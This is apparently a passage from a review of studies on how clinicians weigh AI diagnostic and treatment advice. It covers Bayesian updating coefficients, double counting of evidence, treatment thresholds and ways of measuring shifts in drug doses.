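For the negative AI result, the likelihood ratio of 1/3 raised to the power 0.55 is also about 0.55, so odds of 1 to 1 become 0.55 to 1, a probability of 35%. The physician has lowered her estimate by 15 percentage points when she should have lowered it by 25.

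Physicians treated positive and negative AI results as equally informative, changing their estimates by about 15 points in either direction. With the dipstick, they correctly gave more weight to a negative result. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Danish doctors learn that a negative result on this dipstick helps rule out infection, but they have no such rule for a new AI tool, and reading its sensitivity and specificity did not give them one. General caution about AI is a weaker explanation, because it should also have reduced the response to positive results, but the coefficient for positive results, 0.87, is not statistically distinguishable from 1.

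These coefficients average together physicians who used the AI and physicians who ignored it. Among adopters alone, they were 1.26 for positive results and 0.77 for negative ones, which would move a 50% estimate to 71% or 30%, so adopters also moved about equally far in both directions. Comparing their coefficients with those of dipstick adopters is riskier because the researchers selected adopters by how far they moved, which removed a third of the AI group but only a fifteenth of the dipstick group.

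The other coefficient, δ, measures how much weight physicians gave their own initial estimate. It was 0.87 in the AI group and 0.82 in the dipstick group. A value below 1 pulls estimates towards 50%, whatever the test result. A physician who starts at 20% and sees a negative AI result would end at about 14%, whereas Bayes' rule gives 8%. Random errors in recording the initial estimate also push δ below 1, so a value below 1 does not necessarily mean that physicians neglected their first impression.

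### Antibiotics after a negative result

A physician will usually prescribe if she thinks the chance of infection exceeds her treatment threshold, the probability above which treating does more good than harm. If she lowers her estimate only to 35% instead of 25%, it may stay above that threshold.

The clearest evidence comes from 210 decisions in which a physician had intended to prescribe antibiotics and then saw a negative result. Physicians dropped the prescription in 40% of these decisions when the result was labelled as a dipstick's, and the rate was about 15 percentage points lower when it was labelled as an AI's (p = 0.037). Across all negative results, physicians prescribed antibiotics 14% of the time with the dipstick label, and the rate was about 4 percentage points higher with the AI label, though the evidence for this difference was weaker (p = 0.09). After positive results,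 prescribing did not differ detectably between the labels.

Huang and colleagues measured only whether prescribing decisions moved in the direction the result implied. They did not judge whether any prescription was correct, because that would have meant deciding which fictional patients had an infection. In national records, physicians who prescribed more in the survey worked in clinics that prescribed more for similar patients, so answers to the written cases reflect real habits to some degree.

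### Counting the same evidence twice

An AI often uses information that the clinician can also see. If she treats the AI's result as independent of that information, she counts the information twice.

The second part of the Danish experiment tested this with three more cases, in which physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. The researchers told 177 randomly chosen physicians that the AI had already used the dipstick result, and repeated this on every decision screen. They told the other 195 that it had not.

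For physicians who had seen the AI tool in the first part, the dipstick now had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 50%, giving a positive likelihood ratio of 1.4. If the two results are independent, two positives multiply the odds by 2 × 1.4 = 2.8, which raises a 50% estimate to 74%. If the AI's output already fully reflects the dipstick result, the second positive adds no information and the estimate should stay at 67%.

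Physicians changed their probability estimates by about 21 points whichever description they read. The difference between the groups was 0.2 points, and the confidence interval ruled out a difference of more than about 3. If they had followed Bayes' rule, those who knew about the overlap would have changed their estimates by 7.3 points less.

The double counting also appears to have affected treatment. Huang and colleagues compared cases with identical symptoms. The same physicians first saw a positive AI result alone, and later saw one beside a positive dipstick result that the AI had already used. Prescribing rose from about 8% to about 16%. The cases with both results always came second, so growing familiarity with the tool might explain part of the rise. Hiding the dipstick result would prevent double counting, but more than three quarters of the physicians said it was important to see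 it separately.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had already reported the same error among radiologists. They varied whether radiologists reading chest X-rays saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The current version of the paper (2026) reports that the AI was more accurate than 78% of the 227 radiologists, judged against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists. Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities moved their own estimates towards them but became no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, did make radiologists more accurate.

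The average effect of the AI combined gains and losses. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and got worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. To explain this, the researchers used data from the 68 radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without the AI, and fitted a similar equation:

log(odds with AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds without AI) + error

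In the best-fitting version, radiologists gave the AI much less weight (b = 0.26) than their own reading (d = 0.88). An AI prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 4 multiplied them by about 1.4, raising a 50% estimate to 59% instead of 80%.

Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself explain why radiologists got worse, because even a small adjustment in the right direction improves an estimate. The researchers attribute the decline to radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of X-rays. A radiologist puts the chance at 40% for a particular image, and the AI puts it at 30%. If she treats the AI's figure as separate evidence, she will raise her estimate, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. But the AI's lower figure is based on the same image, so it is more likely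 a reason to lower her estimate. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas they should have lowered them according to the Bayesian benchmark.

The weight of advice would misdescribe this error. The radiologist in the example has moved away from the AI's 30%, so her weight is negative. Researchers would usually replace it with 0, which would record her as having ignored advice that influenced her.

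### Radiologists who know how often they are right

Clinicians who can tell when they are likely to be wrong should find it easier to decide when to follow advice. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, tested this by reanalysing the data from all 227 radiologists. Martin measured the gap between each radiologist's average confidence and their accuracy without AI. For example, a radiologist who is 95% confident on average and right 90% of the time has a gap of five percentage points.

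Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with smaller gaps gained more from the AI. A gap one standard deviation smaller was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points in accuracy (p = 0.026). This is small in absolute terms, but nearly as large as the average gain from the AI in this analysis, which was 0.52 points.

The gap is a crude measure, because a radiologist who is overconfident about hard cases and underconfident about easy ones can have a gap of zero. Martin also tried a stricter measure, which compares confidence with accuracy within each of ten confidence bands. On that measure, the association was weaker and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24). The data are consistent with self-knowledge helping, but they don't establish that it does.

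### Cues about accuracy and confidence

Telling clinicians how accurate an AI is overall may help them decide how much to rely on it, but not which recommendations to reject. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that combined an overall accuracy figure with a signal for each case. The 72 physicians, all trained to use AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

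In the trial's design, one of the two groups saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal beside each recommendation. According to the trial's registry record, three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average rating determined the colour. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that accuracy but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

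Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covered their list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Without separate acceptance rates for the correct and the flawed recommendations, the score can't show whether the cues made physicians' reliance better calibrated.

The coloured signal is also a second piece of AI advice. A physician who rejects a recommendation marked red may be deferring to the three models instead of judging the recommendation herself. The signal's value in practice would depend on whether those models detect ChatGPT's mistakes, which may be harder to spot than errors researchers plant. One of the three was GPT-5.1, so it might make some of the same mistakes. The same group received both cues, so the trial can't show which one helped.

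### When departing from the benchmark is reasonable

To calculate the Bayesian benchmark, researchers need to know how accurate the advice is. They seldom know this as exactly as in the Danish study, where they set the accuracy themselves. Agarwal and colleagues had to estimate how informative the AI was, using a separate statistical model trained on the radiologists' answers and the specialists' verdicts. Any error in that model or in the verdicts would affect their estimates of how much radiologists should have revised their judgements.

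Clinicians may also doubt the accuracy figures they receive. Under Bayes' rule, a doctor who suspects that a new tool performs worse in practice than its developers report should revise her probability estimate less than the reported figures imply. An updating coefficient of 0.55 could therefore reflect either this kind of doubt or a failure to understand what a negative result means. Agarwal and colleagues likewise leave open whether their radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked.

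Such doubts may fade with experience, but a single-session study cannot detect this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists initially rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was reliable, or begun to check it less carefully.

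A clinician may also know something about the patient that the AI does not. If a study records no initial answer, this private information can make a sound decision look like under-reliance. Recording an initial probability removes part of the problem, because her first estimate should already reflect what she knows. Her private information explains why she starts at 70% when a colleague starts at 50%, but not why she should respond less to the same result.

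Private information about the advice itself can justify a smaller response. Suppose an AI predicts infections from medical records, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60% among patients whose records are complete. A doctor knows that her patient moved to the country last month and has almost no records. For this patient the result may carry little information (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and if so, she is right to leave her estimate at 50%. A researcher who applied the published accuracy would give her an updating coefficient of 0 and count her as having ignored good advice.

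## Why treatment advice needs a different measure

Diagnostic advice is about a fact, such as whether a patient has an infection, while treatment advice is about what to do. A clinician can accept every fact behind treatment advice and still have good reason to do something else. If researchers score treatment decisions the way they score diagnoses, with a single correct answer, they may count that clinician as under-relying on the AI.

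In *Management Reasoning*, Cook, Durning and colleagues (2019) argue that a diagnosis is usually either correct or incorrect, while management, which includes treatment, typically has several reasonable solutions. Patients' preferences and practical constraints should not affect the diagnosis, but they nearly always affect management.

### The outcome of the treatment not given

A biopsy shows whether a lesion was malignant, regardless of the dermatologist's diagnosis. No comparable test shows whether a patient who took one drug would have done better on the one the AI recommended, because researchers can see only how she did on the drug she took.

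A randomised trial helps, but it only compares averages. Suppose that 60% of patients recover on drug A and 70% on drug B. Everyone who would recover on A might also recover on B, along with another 10% of patients. But the figures would be the same if 30% of patients recovered only on A, 40% only on B, and 30% on either. A clinician who rejects advice to use B may therefore have chosen the better drug for her patient, but the patient's recovery would not prove it, because the patient might have recovered on B too. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) argues that nobody can know in advance how much a treatment will help or harm a particular patient, so clinicians have to rely on results from groups.

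The same gap affects evaluations of the AI itself. In *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes*, Lozhkina, Piazza and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recommend combinations of glucose-lowering drugs and tested it on 256 past courses of treatment. They counted a treatment as successful if HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose, fell by at least 0.3 percentage points and heavier patients did not gain weight. The doctors' treatments succeeded in 131 cases (51%). These treatments matched the model's recommendation in only 34 cases, of which 22 (65%) succeeded. In the other 222 cases, nobody knows what the recommended drugs would have done.

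The 65% is weak evidence that the advice was good. The model's advantage over strict adherence to clinical guidelines could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). Patients whose treatment matched the advice also started with a higher average HbA1c (8.5% against 7.6%). Lozhkina and colleagues take this as a sign that these patients were not easier cases, but a higher starting level also leaves more room for HbA1c to fall.

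### More than one acceptable plan

Goh and colleagues give the example of a two-centimetre lung nodule that doctors find by accident in a hospital patient. A nodule of that size in the upper lung has a high chance of being cancer. An immediate biopsy might suit a patient who is unlikely to return for follow-up, while a scheduled biopsy might suit one whose health system can make sure she returns. A patient reluctant to have an invasive procedure might have a PET scan first, and one with a short life expectancy might need only repeat imaging.

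Suppose an AI recommends immediate biopsy for all four patients, and each doctor chooses the plan that suits her own patient. Three of the four doctors would count as rejecting the advice, even though they may all agree with the AI about the chance of cancer.

Doctors' choices also vary widely in practice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, doctors without AI chose an average of 7.7 different plans for the same case. This variation makes it harder to defend any single plan as "correct", though it doesn't show that all the plans were acceptable.

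### Costs, side effects and the patient's wishes

Even if doctors knew exactly what each treatment would do, they might not agree on which was best. One drug may lower blood sugar further while another causes less nausea, and the choice between them depends on how much the patient minds nausea. Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2022), in *Management reasoning scripts*, studied ten videos of simulated consultations. The faults they observed included assuming a patient's preferences, for example that effectiveness matters more to her than side effects.

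Lozhkina and colleagues also asked 12 GPs and 12 specialists to compare their model's advice with the guidelines' advice for 18 patients. For six patients, the model recommended replacing a GLP-1 receptor agonist with an SGLT2 inhibitor, another class of diabetes drug. The GPs were sceptical because of high costs and possible side effects, and the specialists generally shared their concerns. Some GPs nevertheless accepted that the advice was medically sound.

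Those objections were about things the model's definition of success left out. It covered blood sugar and weight, but not price or other side effects. A doctor who refuses the drug because her patient can't afford it may fully believe the model's forecast.

### Plans with parts and degrees

For another seven patients, the model recommended replacing insulin with an SGLT2 inhibitor. The GPs found this useful but preferred to reduce the insulin gradually. This is partial adoption, which neither "accepted" nor "rejected" describes. A doctor's response may also change over time, because treatment involves monitoring and frequent adjustment (*Enhancing therapeutic reasoning*). A doctor who tapers insulin over three months may end up with the plan the AI recommended, but a study that records only her first prescription would miss this.

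For the last five patients, the model recommended withdrawing insulin, and the doctors hesitated because they thought the patients' blood sugar was too high. Here they doubted the medical advice itself, but an acceptance rate would not distinguish that doubt from objections to the cost or a preference for going more slowly.

Lozhkina and colleagues report that doctors did not routinely follow the recommendations, but they give no acceptance rate and only summarise the doctors' reasons. Their evaluation is therefore better evidence that such reasons exist than of how common they are. Lozhkina works for Metadvice, which supplies the model. The company has little reason to exaggerate how often doctors refuse its advice, though it might prefer to attribute refusals to cost rather than to poor advice.

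### The treatment threshold

The idea of a treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treatment is worthwhile, comes from the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, and Djulbegovic and colleagues set out the derivation. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. Treating is the better choice when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm:

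p × B > (1 − p) × H

The two sides are equal at the threshold:

treatment threshold = H ÷ (H + B)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

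Two people can agree on all the medical evidence and still have different thresholds. Suppose 20% of patients with a disease will develop a dangerous blood clot if untreated. A drug halves that risk but causes serious bleeding in 2% of everyone who takes it. For a patient who considers a bleed as bad as a clot, H is 2 points, and B is the 10 points of clots prevented minus the 2 points of bleeding, or 8. The threshold is 2 ÷ (2 + 8) = 20%. If another patient considers a bleed twice as bad as a clot, H is 4 and B is 10 − 4 = 6, so her threshold is 40%. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight of this kind to the original model to reflect the decision-maker's values.

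The formula changes when an AI predicts the event that the treatment is meant to prevent, such as another clot in someone who has already had one. The original formula would then count the clots twice, once in the probability and once in the benefit. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead divide the harm of treatment by the proportion of events it prevents. If a bleed counts the same as a clot, the threshold for the same drug is a 4% risk of another clot (0.02 ÷ 0.5). At that risk, the drug prevents one clot for every bleed it causes.

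Doctors can often order a test before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) therefore derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Between the two, she should test and base treatment on the result, and above the higher one she should treat without testing. A doctor who fully accepts an AI's probability might therefore order a test, and a study that offers only "treat" and "don't treat" would not record that response.

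### One probability, two decisions

Suppose an AI tells four clinicians that a patient has a 30% chance of disease. None of them had planned to treat her.

| Clinician | Treatment threshold | Probability before advice | Probability after advice | Weight of advice | Treats after advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 30% | 1 | Yes |
| B | 40% | 10% | 30% | 1 | No |
| C | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0 | No |
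| D | 20% | 19% | 21% | 0.18 | Yes |

Clinicians A and B both fully adopt the AI's probability of 30%. A treats because 30% is above her treatment threshold, and B does not because it is below hers. A study that scored only their actions would record B as uninfluenced by the advice, just like C, who ignored it. It would also give A the same score as D, who barely changed her estimate.

When an AI recommends "treat" instead of giving a probability, a clinician may reject the advice even though she agrees with the AI about the probability. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* explains that choosing an action requires a judgement of how bad the outcome would be for each combination of action and patient state, as well as a probability. If the judgements built into the AI imply a treatment threshold of 20%, it will recommend treating this patient. B will refuse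 because she weighs the outcomes differently. Researchers can't detect this unless they ask clinicians for their own probability estimates, as they did in the Danish experiment on urinary tract infections.

Some evidence suggests that doctors' actions depend on more than the probability of disease. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases of possible pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The stated probability was always 50%, but the benefits and harms of treatment varied. Fewer participants chose to treat as the benefit fell relative to the harm, and the same happened in cases of leukaemia. The instructions may partly explain the result, because they told participants to treat when the probability exceeded a stated threshold.

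*A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* (Boland and Lehmann, 2010) estimated how much thresholds differ among doctors. Glaucoma specialists reviewed 50 simulated patients with raised eye pressure and said how likely they would be to recommend treatment. Boland and Lehmann calculated each patient's five-year risk of glaucoma from a published formula and found the risk at which each doctor was equally likely to recommend treatment or not. The average threshold for the 56 doctors in the analysis was 23%. Thresholds most commonly fell between 10% and 20%, but some doctors would have treated nearly every patient and others almost none.

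The doctors never saw the calculated risks. A doctor who treated almost everyone may have had a low threshold for treatment or may have overestimated the patients' risk. To distinguish these explanations, researchers studying AI advice would need to ask doctors to estimate each patient's risk as well as recommend whether to treat.

### How others judge a refusal

If rejecting treatment advice is not in itself an error, people should not always judge it to be one. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a fictional lawsuit. An AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably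 careful doctors could have made the same decision.

The researchers analysed answers from 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The table gives the average ratings from the US adults.

| AI's advice | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

Rejecting advice to give the standard dose lowered the rating by 0.71 points. When the advice was to give a nonstandard dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent. The German groups showed the same pattern, although the equivalence test ruled out only differences of half a standard deviation or more.

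The table also separates the influence of the dose from that of the advice. For either dose, the doctor's rating was 0.42 points higher when she had followed the AI than when she had gone against it. Her rating was also 0.29 points higher when she gave the standard dose, whether or not the AI had advised it. When a doctor rejects nonstandard advice and gives the standard dose instead, these two differences nearly cancel out.

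These are opinions about a fictional doctor, and the study did not measure whether real doctors change their prescriptions to avoid blame. But a doctor who expects to be judged this way has a reason to follow standard advice even when she doubts it. If she does, the advice will seem to have changed her mind more than it did.

### Prescribing compared with referral

Doctors might also respond differently to AI advice depending on the kind of decision. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, surveyed 420 US physicians in family and internal medicine between May 2023 and January 2024. Each physician read one of two randomly assigned versions of a case involving a 33-year-old woman and a fictional AI tool called MedAssist. In one version, she had symptoms of depression and might need an antidepressant. In the other, she had symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity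 disorder (ADHD) and might need referral to a specialist. The researchers treated the prescription as the riskier decision.

The survey's primary outcomes were physicians' confidence in their decision, whether MedAssist had increased that confidence, and whether the tool had improved the patient's care. None differed detectably between prescribing and referral, and the estimated differences were all under 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

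Some differences did appear in exploratory analyses. Physicians in the prescribing group rated their trust in MedAssist's consistency 0.21 points lower and their belief that its benefits would outweigh its risks 0.18 points lower. They also reported relying slightly more on their own examination. Kim and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons in the primary analysis but not in the exploratory ones, so some of these small differences may be due to chance.

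Physicians in the survey reported what they would do only after seeing MedAssist's result, so the survey can't show whether the advice changed their decisions. Self-reports can also be a poor guide to behaviour. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) found no correlation between how useful doctors said an AI's explanations were and how closely their prescriptions followed its advice.

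The survey also had no diagnostic arm. Prescribing and referral are both management decisions, and the two versions involved different conditions. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether doctors resist treatment advice more than diagnostic advice. Even if doctors were equally willing to follow both kinds, treatment advice would still need a separate measure, because a refusal of it is harder to score.

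### How far treatment differs from diagnosis

Diagnostic standards often rest on expert judgement too, such as the graders' scores in the 2024 diagnostic trial of GPT-4 or the decision of a panel of radiologists. A yes-or-no diagnosis can also depend on an unstated threshold. If one radiologist calls a scan suspicious at a 10% chance of cancer and another waits for 30%, the first may simply be more worried about missing a tumour.

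Some treatments, however, are plainly wrong. If an AI recommends penicillin for a patient with a severe penicillin allergy, a doctor who prescribes it has over-relied on the AI, and researchers can score her decision as they would a diagnosis. *Types of therapeutic errors in the management of osteoporosis* also holds that doctors make errors in treatment, but that it is sometimes very difficult to call a particular decision "correct" or "best".

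A panel can set the standard in less obvious cases. Goh and colleagues convened five people for each case in their trial of management decisions: two generalists, two subspecialists and a member of the research team. Over several rounds, each panel agreed on a scoring guide that gave points for every answer it considered reasonable. Graders agreed on the scores for 328 of 400 completed cases, which shows that they applied the guide consistently, but not that the panel was right about what counts as reasonable. In the sepsis experiment, five experts rated every option in advance, so the researchers could see that doctors often improved on poor advice by choosing a neighbouring plan.

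Guidelines are an easier standard to apply, but using them can count too many decisions as errors. In the diabetes data, doctors strictly followed the guidelines in only 37 of 256 treatments. Treatment succeeded in 54% of those cases and in 51% of the rest. A study that used the guidelines as its reference standard would have marked 86% of the decisions as wrong, even though those treatments succeeded almost as often.

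The difference between diagnosis and treatment is therefore largely one of degree. If experts agree on the best option and no reasonable patient would want another, researchers can use the diagnostic scores. Those scores mean less as experts disagree more, or as the choice depends more on the patient's wishes. Even with an ideal panel, nobody could observe what the rejected treatment would have done for that patient, or determine from medical evidence how much she should mind a side effect.

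### Four results to report separately

Imagine a patient who takes 20 units of insulin a day. Her doctor plans to continue it, and puts the chance that her blood sugar would stay under control without it at 40%. An AI puts the chance at 80% and recommends stopping the insulin and starting a tablet. The doctor raises her estimate to 70%, starts the tablet and cuts the insulin to 10 units. Researchers should report four results:

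- **Belief.** The doctor moved 30 of the 40 points towards the AI's estimate, a weight of 0.75.
- **Action.** She started a tablet and reduced the insulin, neither of which she had planned to do.
- **Distance from the advice.** Her plan now includes the recommended tablet, and her insulin dose is 10 units from the AI's, down from 20.
- **Quality of the decision.** A panel that has not seen the AI's advice might rate her final plan above both her original plan and the AI's.

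A single acceptance score would leave out most of this. Researchers would also have to decide how many units of insulin count as much as starting a tablet in order to combine the two into one measure of distance.

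## Measuring the effect of advice on drug doses

When an AI recommends a drug dose, researchers can measure a clinician's response on the same scale as the advice. A doctor can choose any amount between her own dose and the AI's. Suppose an AI recommends 200 ml of fluid an hour, and a doctor who had planned 100 ml gives 190. A study that records only whether she gave the recommended dose would record the same result for her as for a colleague who stayed at 100.

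In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) argued for measuring the "response shift", the difference between a person's answers before and after AI advice. Their clinical example was the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses for intensive care patients with sepsis (a severe infection with organ failure). They tested the measure on a simpler task: 167 people recruited online predicted Portuguese students' exam grades before and after seeing an AI's prediction. The experiment shows that the procedure is workable, but it did not test how doctors respond to advice about doses.

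A shift in dose also requires no reference standard. This is useful in sepsis, where the best doses for an individual patient are unknown.

### One patient, two drugs

Suppose a doctor is treating a patient with sepsis. She plans to give fluid and noradrenaline, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure). The AI recommends twice as much of each, and she changes both doses.

| Drug | Initial dose | AI's dose | Final dose | Change | Weight of advice |
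|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid (ml/h) | 100 | 200 | 180 | +80 (80%) | 0.8 |
| Noradrenaline (µg/kg/min) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 | +0.02 (20%) | 0.2 |

Her average weight is 0.5, which describes neither decision. The decisions are also connected, because fluid can raise blood pressure too, and a doctor who gives much more of it may reasonably expect to need less noradrenaline. Her low weight for noradrenaline could therefore result from accepting the advice about fluid. Researchers should report each drug separately and also show how the changes in the two doses are related.

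The changes can't be added, because they are in different units. One solution is to divide each change by the amount doctors ordinarily differ. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reported that the initial doses of 19 intensive care physicians differed from the group average by a mean of 217 ml/h for fluid and 0.04 µg/kg/min for noradrenaline. On that scale, the doctor in the example changed fluid by 80 ÷ 217 = 0.37 and noradrenaline by 0.02 ÷ 0.04 = 0.5. Noradrenaline therefore appears to have changed more, although its weight of advice is only a quarter of fluid's.

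Researchers must also choose between measuring absolute and relative change in dose. An extra 50 ml/h doubles a dose of 50 ml/h but increases a dose of 500 ml/h by only 10%. Relative change reflects that difference, but it is undefined when the patient was not already receiving the drug.

Neither kind of change shows whether the patient would notice a difference. An extra 90 ml/h adds up to less than half a cup if the doctor reviews the dose after an hour, but more than two litres if it continues for a day. Researchers can ask clinicians beforehand what change would matter for each patient, then report how many decisions changed by at least that much.

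### The same patients with and without advice

Nagendran and colleagues tested the AI Clinician's advice on 86 intensive care doctors in their 2023 study. Each doctor completed 16 trials, of which the first four were practice, and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour in each. Every doctor worked in all four arms of the experiment, with different patients in each:

- the patient's data alone, which served as the baseline;
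- the data and the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients;
- the data and the AI's recommended doses;
- the data, the AI's doses and an explanation, which listed five features that made the patient typical of the group to which the AI had assigned her.

The doctors gave no initial answer. Instead, the researchers compared the doses that doctors who saw different information chose for the same patient, and did not treat any dose as correct.

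| Information added | Shift in fluid (ml/h) | Shift in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI's doses | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI's doses and explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

These are absolute shifts, so a difference of 50 ml/h in either direction counts as 50. Chance differences between groups therefore add to the total instead of cancelling out. If two groups of ten doctors see the same patient without advice, and their doses have a standard deviation of 200 ml/h, the groups' average doses will typically differ by about 70 ml/h by chance. An absolute shift is hard to interpret without knowing how large it would be between two groups that both received no advice.

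The p-values are evidence that the AI's advice changed doses, but weaker evidence that it had more influence than other doctors' doses. Nagendran and colleagues report no direct test of the difference between 90 and 70 ml/h. They also point out that the AI's recommendations differed in size from the other doctors' doses, so one may have been further from what participants would have given. The format differed too, because the AI gave a single dose of each drug while the information about other doctors showed a range.

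An absolute shift also doesn't show whether doctors moved towards the advice. Researchers can check this by calculating a weight for the group:

group weight = (average dose with advice − average dose without) ÷ (AI's dose − average dose without)

If doctors without advice give 150 ml/h on average, doctors with advice give 100 and the AI recommends 50, the group weight is 0.5. If doctors with advice instead give 200, the absolute shift is still 50 ml/h, but the group weight is −0.5. The group weight has the same problem as an individual doctor's weight when the gap between the dose without advice and the recommended dose is small.

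### Averages that hide changes

Measuring dose changes without regard to their direction can make chance variation look like influence. Averaging the changes can hide real influence, because increases and decreases can cancel out. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* reports both the average dose and the individual changes. Doctors chose the radiation dose per session for patients with lung or liver cancer, saw an AI's recommendation and chose again. They changed the dose in 41 of 72 lung decisions and 34 of 72 liver decisions, but most tests comparing average doses before and after the advice showed no detectable difference.

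A higher dose is more likely to control the tumour but also more likely to damage healthy tissue. Doctors raised the dose in about three quarters of the lung decisions they changed and lowered it in about three quarters of the liver ones. The researchers infer that the doctors were mostly trying to control lung tumours and to protect patients with liver cancer from complications.

Doctors also tended to change their dose more when their initial dose was further from the AI's (correlations of 0.53 for lung and 0.60 for liver). Some of this correlation could arise even if the AI had no influence, because researchers subtract the initial dose to calculate both the change and the distance from the AI. A doctor whose initial dose is unusually high will probably choose a lower one when deciding again, and the AI's dose will probably be lower too.

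Advice can also change how much doctors' doses differ. In the 2023 sepsis experiment, doses varied more between doctors when the recommendation was higher than the baseline average, and less when it was lower. Nagendran and colleagues don't explain this pattern, but the few doctors who would have given very large doses may have given less after a low recommendation, while a high one may have raised doses only among the doctors who followed it. Less variation is not necessarily an improvement, since doctors may all move towards the same poor dose.

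### Explanations and self-reports

In the sepsis experiment, adding an explanation to the AI's recommended doses did not detectably shift doctors' doses any further. The advice alone may already have persuaded every doctor who was open to it. Some doctors also said that the features in the explanation did not seem physiologically plausible. The experiment tested only one basic kind of explanation, so a better one might still have an effect.

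Neither the doctors' ratings of the explanations nor their earlier answers about their attitude to AI predicted how close their doses were to the AI's. But closeness measures agreement with the AI rather than how much its advice changed the doses, so the experiment can't rule out a relationship between the self-reports and the advice's influence.

Other evidence also suggests that self-reports miss much of what doctors do. In the eye-tracking study, Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful physicians rated each of four explanations and how often they looked at it, although the sample of 19 physicians was too small to rule one out. In the radiotherapy study, one doctor gave the AI's recommendations the highest possible trust score for all eight lung patients but did not change any doses.

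### Changing a dose and stopping the AI

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, studied the same kind of decision at a simulated bedside. Each of 38 physicians, 19 of whom provided eye-tracking data, examined six patients, represented by a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart, while a researcher played the nurse. In each of the 228 trials, the physician prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, saw a recommendation that the researchers had invented, and prescribed again. The recommended doses were safe in 152 trials and unsafe in the other 76, meaning far too high or too low for one or both drugs.

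Physicians changed at least one dose in 105 trials (46%), counting any change, however small. The study had no group that prescribed twice without advice.

The researchers also asked physicians whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically. They asked this separately from whether the physicians agreed with the advice, because a physician might prefer another dose without thinking the AI's was dangerous. Physicians said they would stop 83% of unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of safe ones.

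The paper's abstract instead states that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations and 29% rejected safe ones. Only the 92% includes physicians who asked a senior colleague for help without stopping the advice. Physicians also asked for help after 36% of safe recommendations. Counting those requests would raise the figure for safe advice to between 36% and 65%, depending on how often physicians both asked for help and stopped the advice. Many requests had little to do with the advice, since physicians wanted help in 40% of trials before they saw any.

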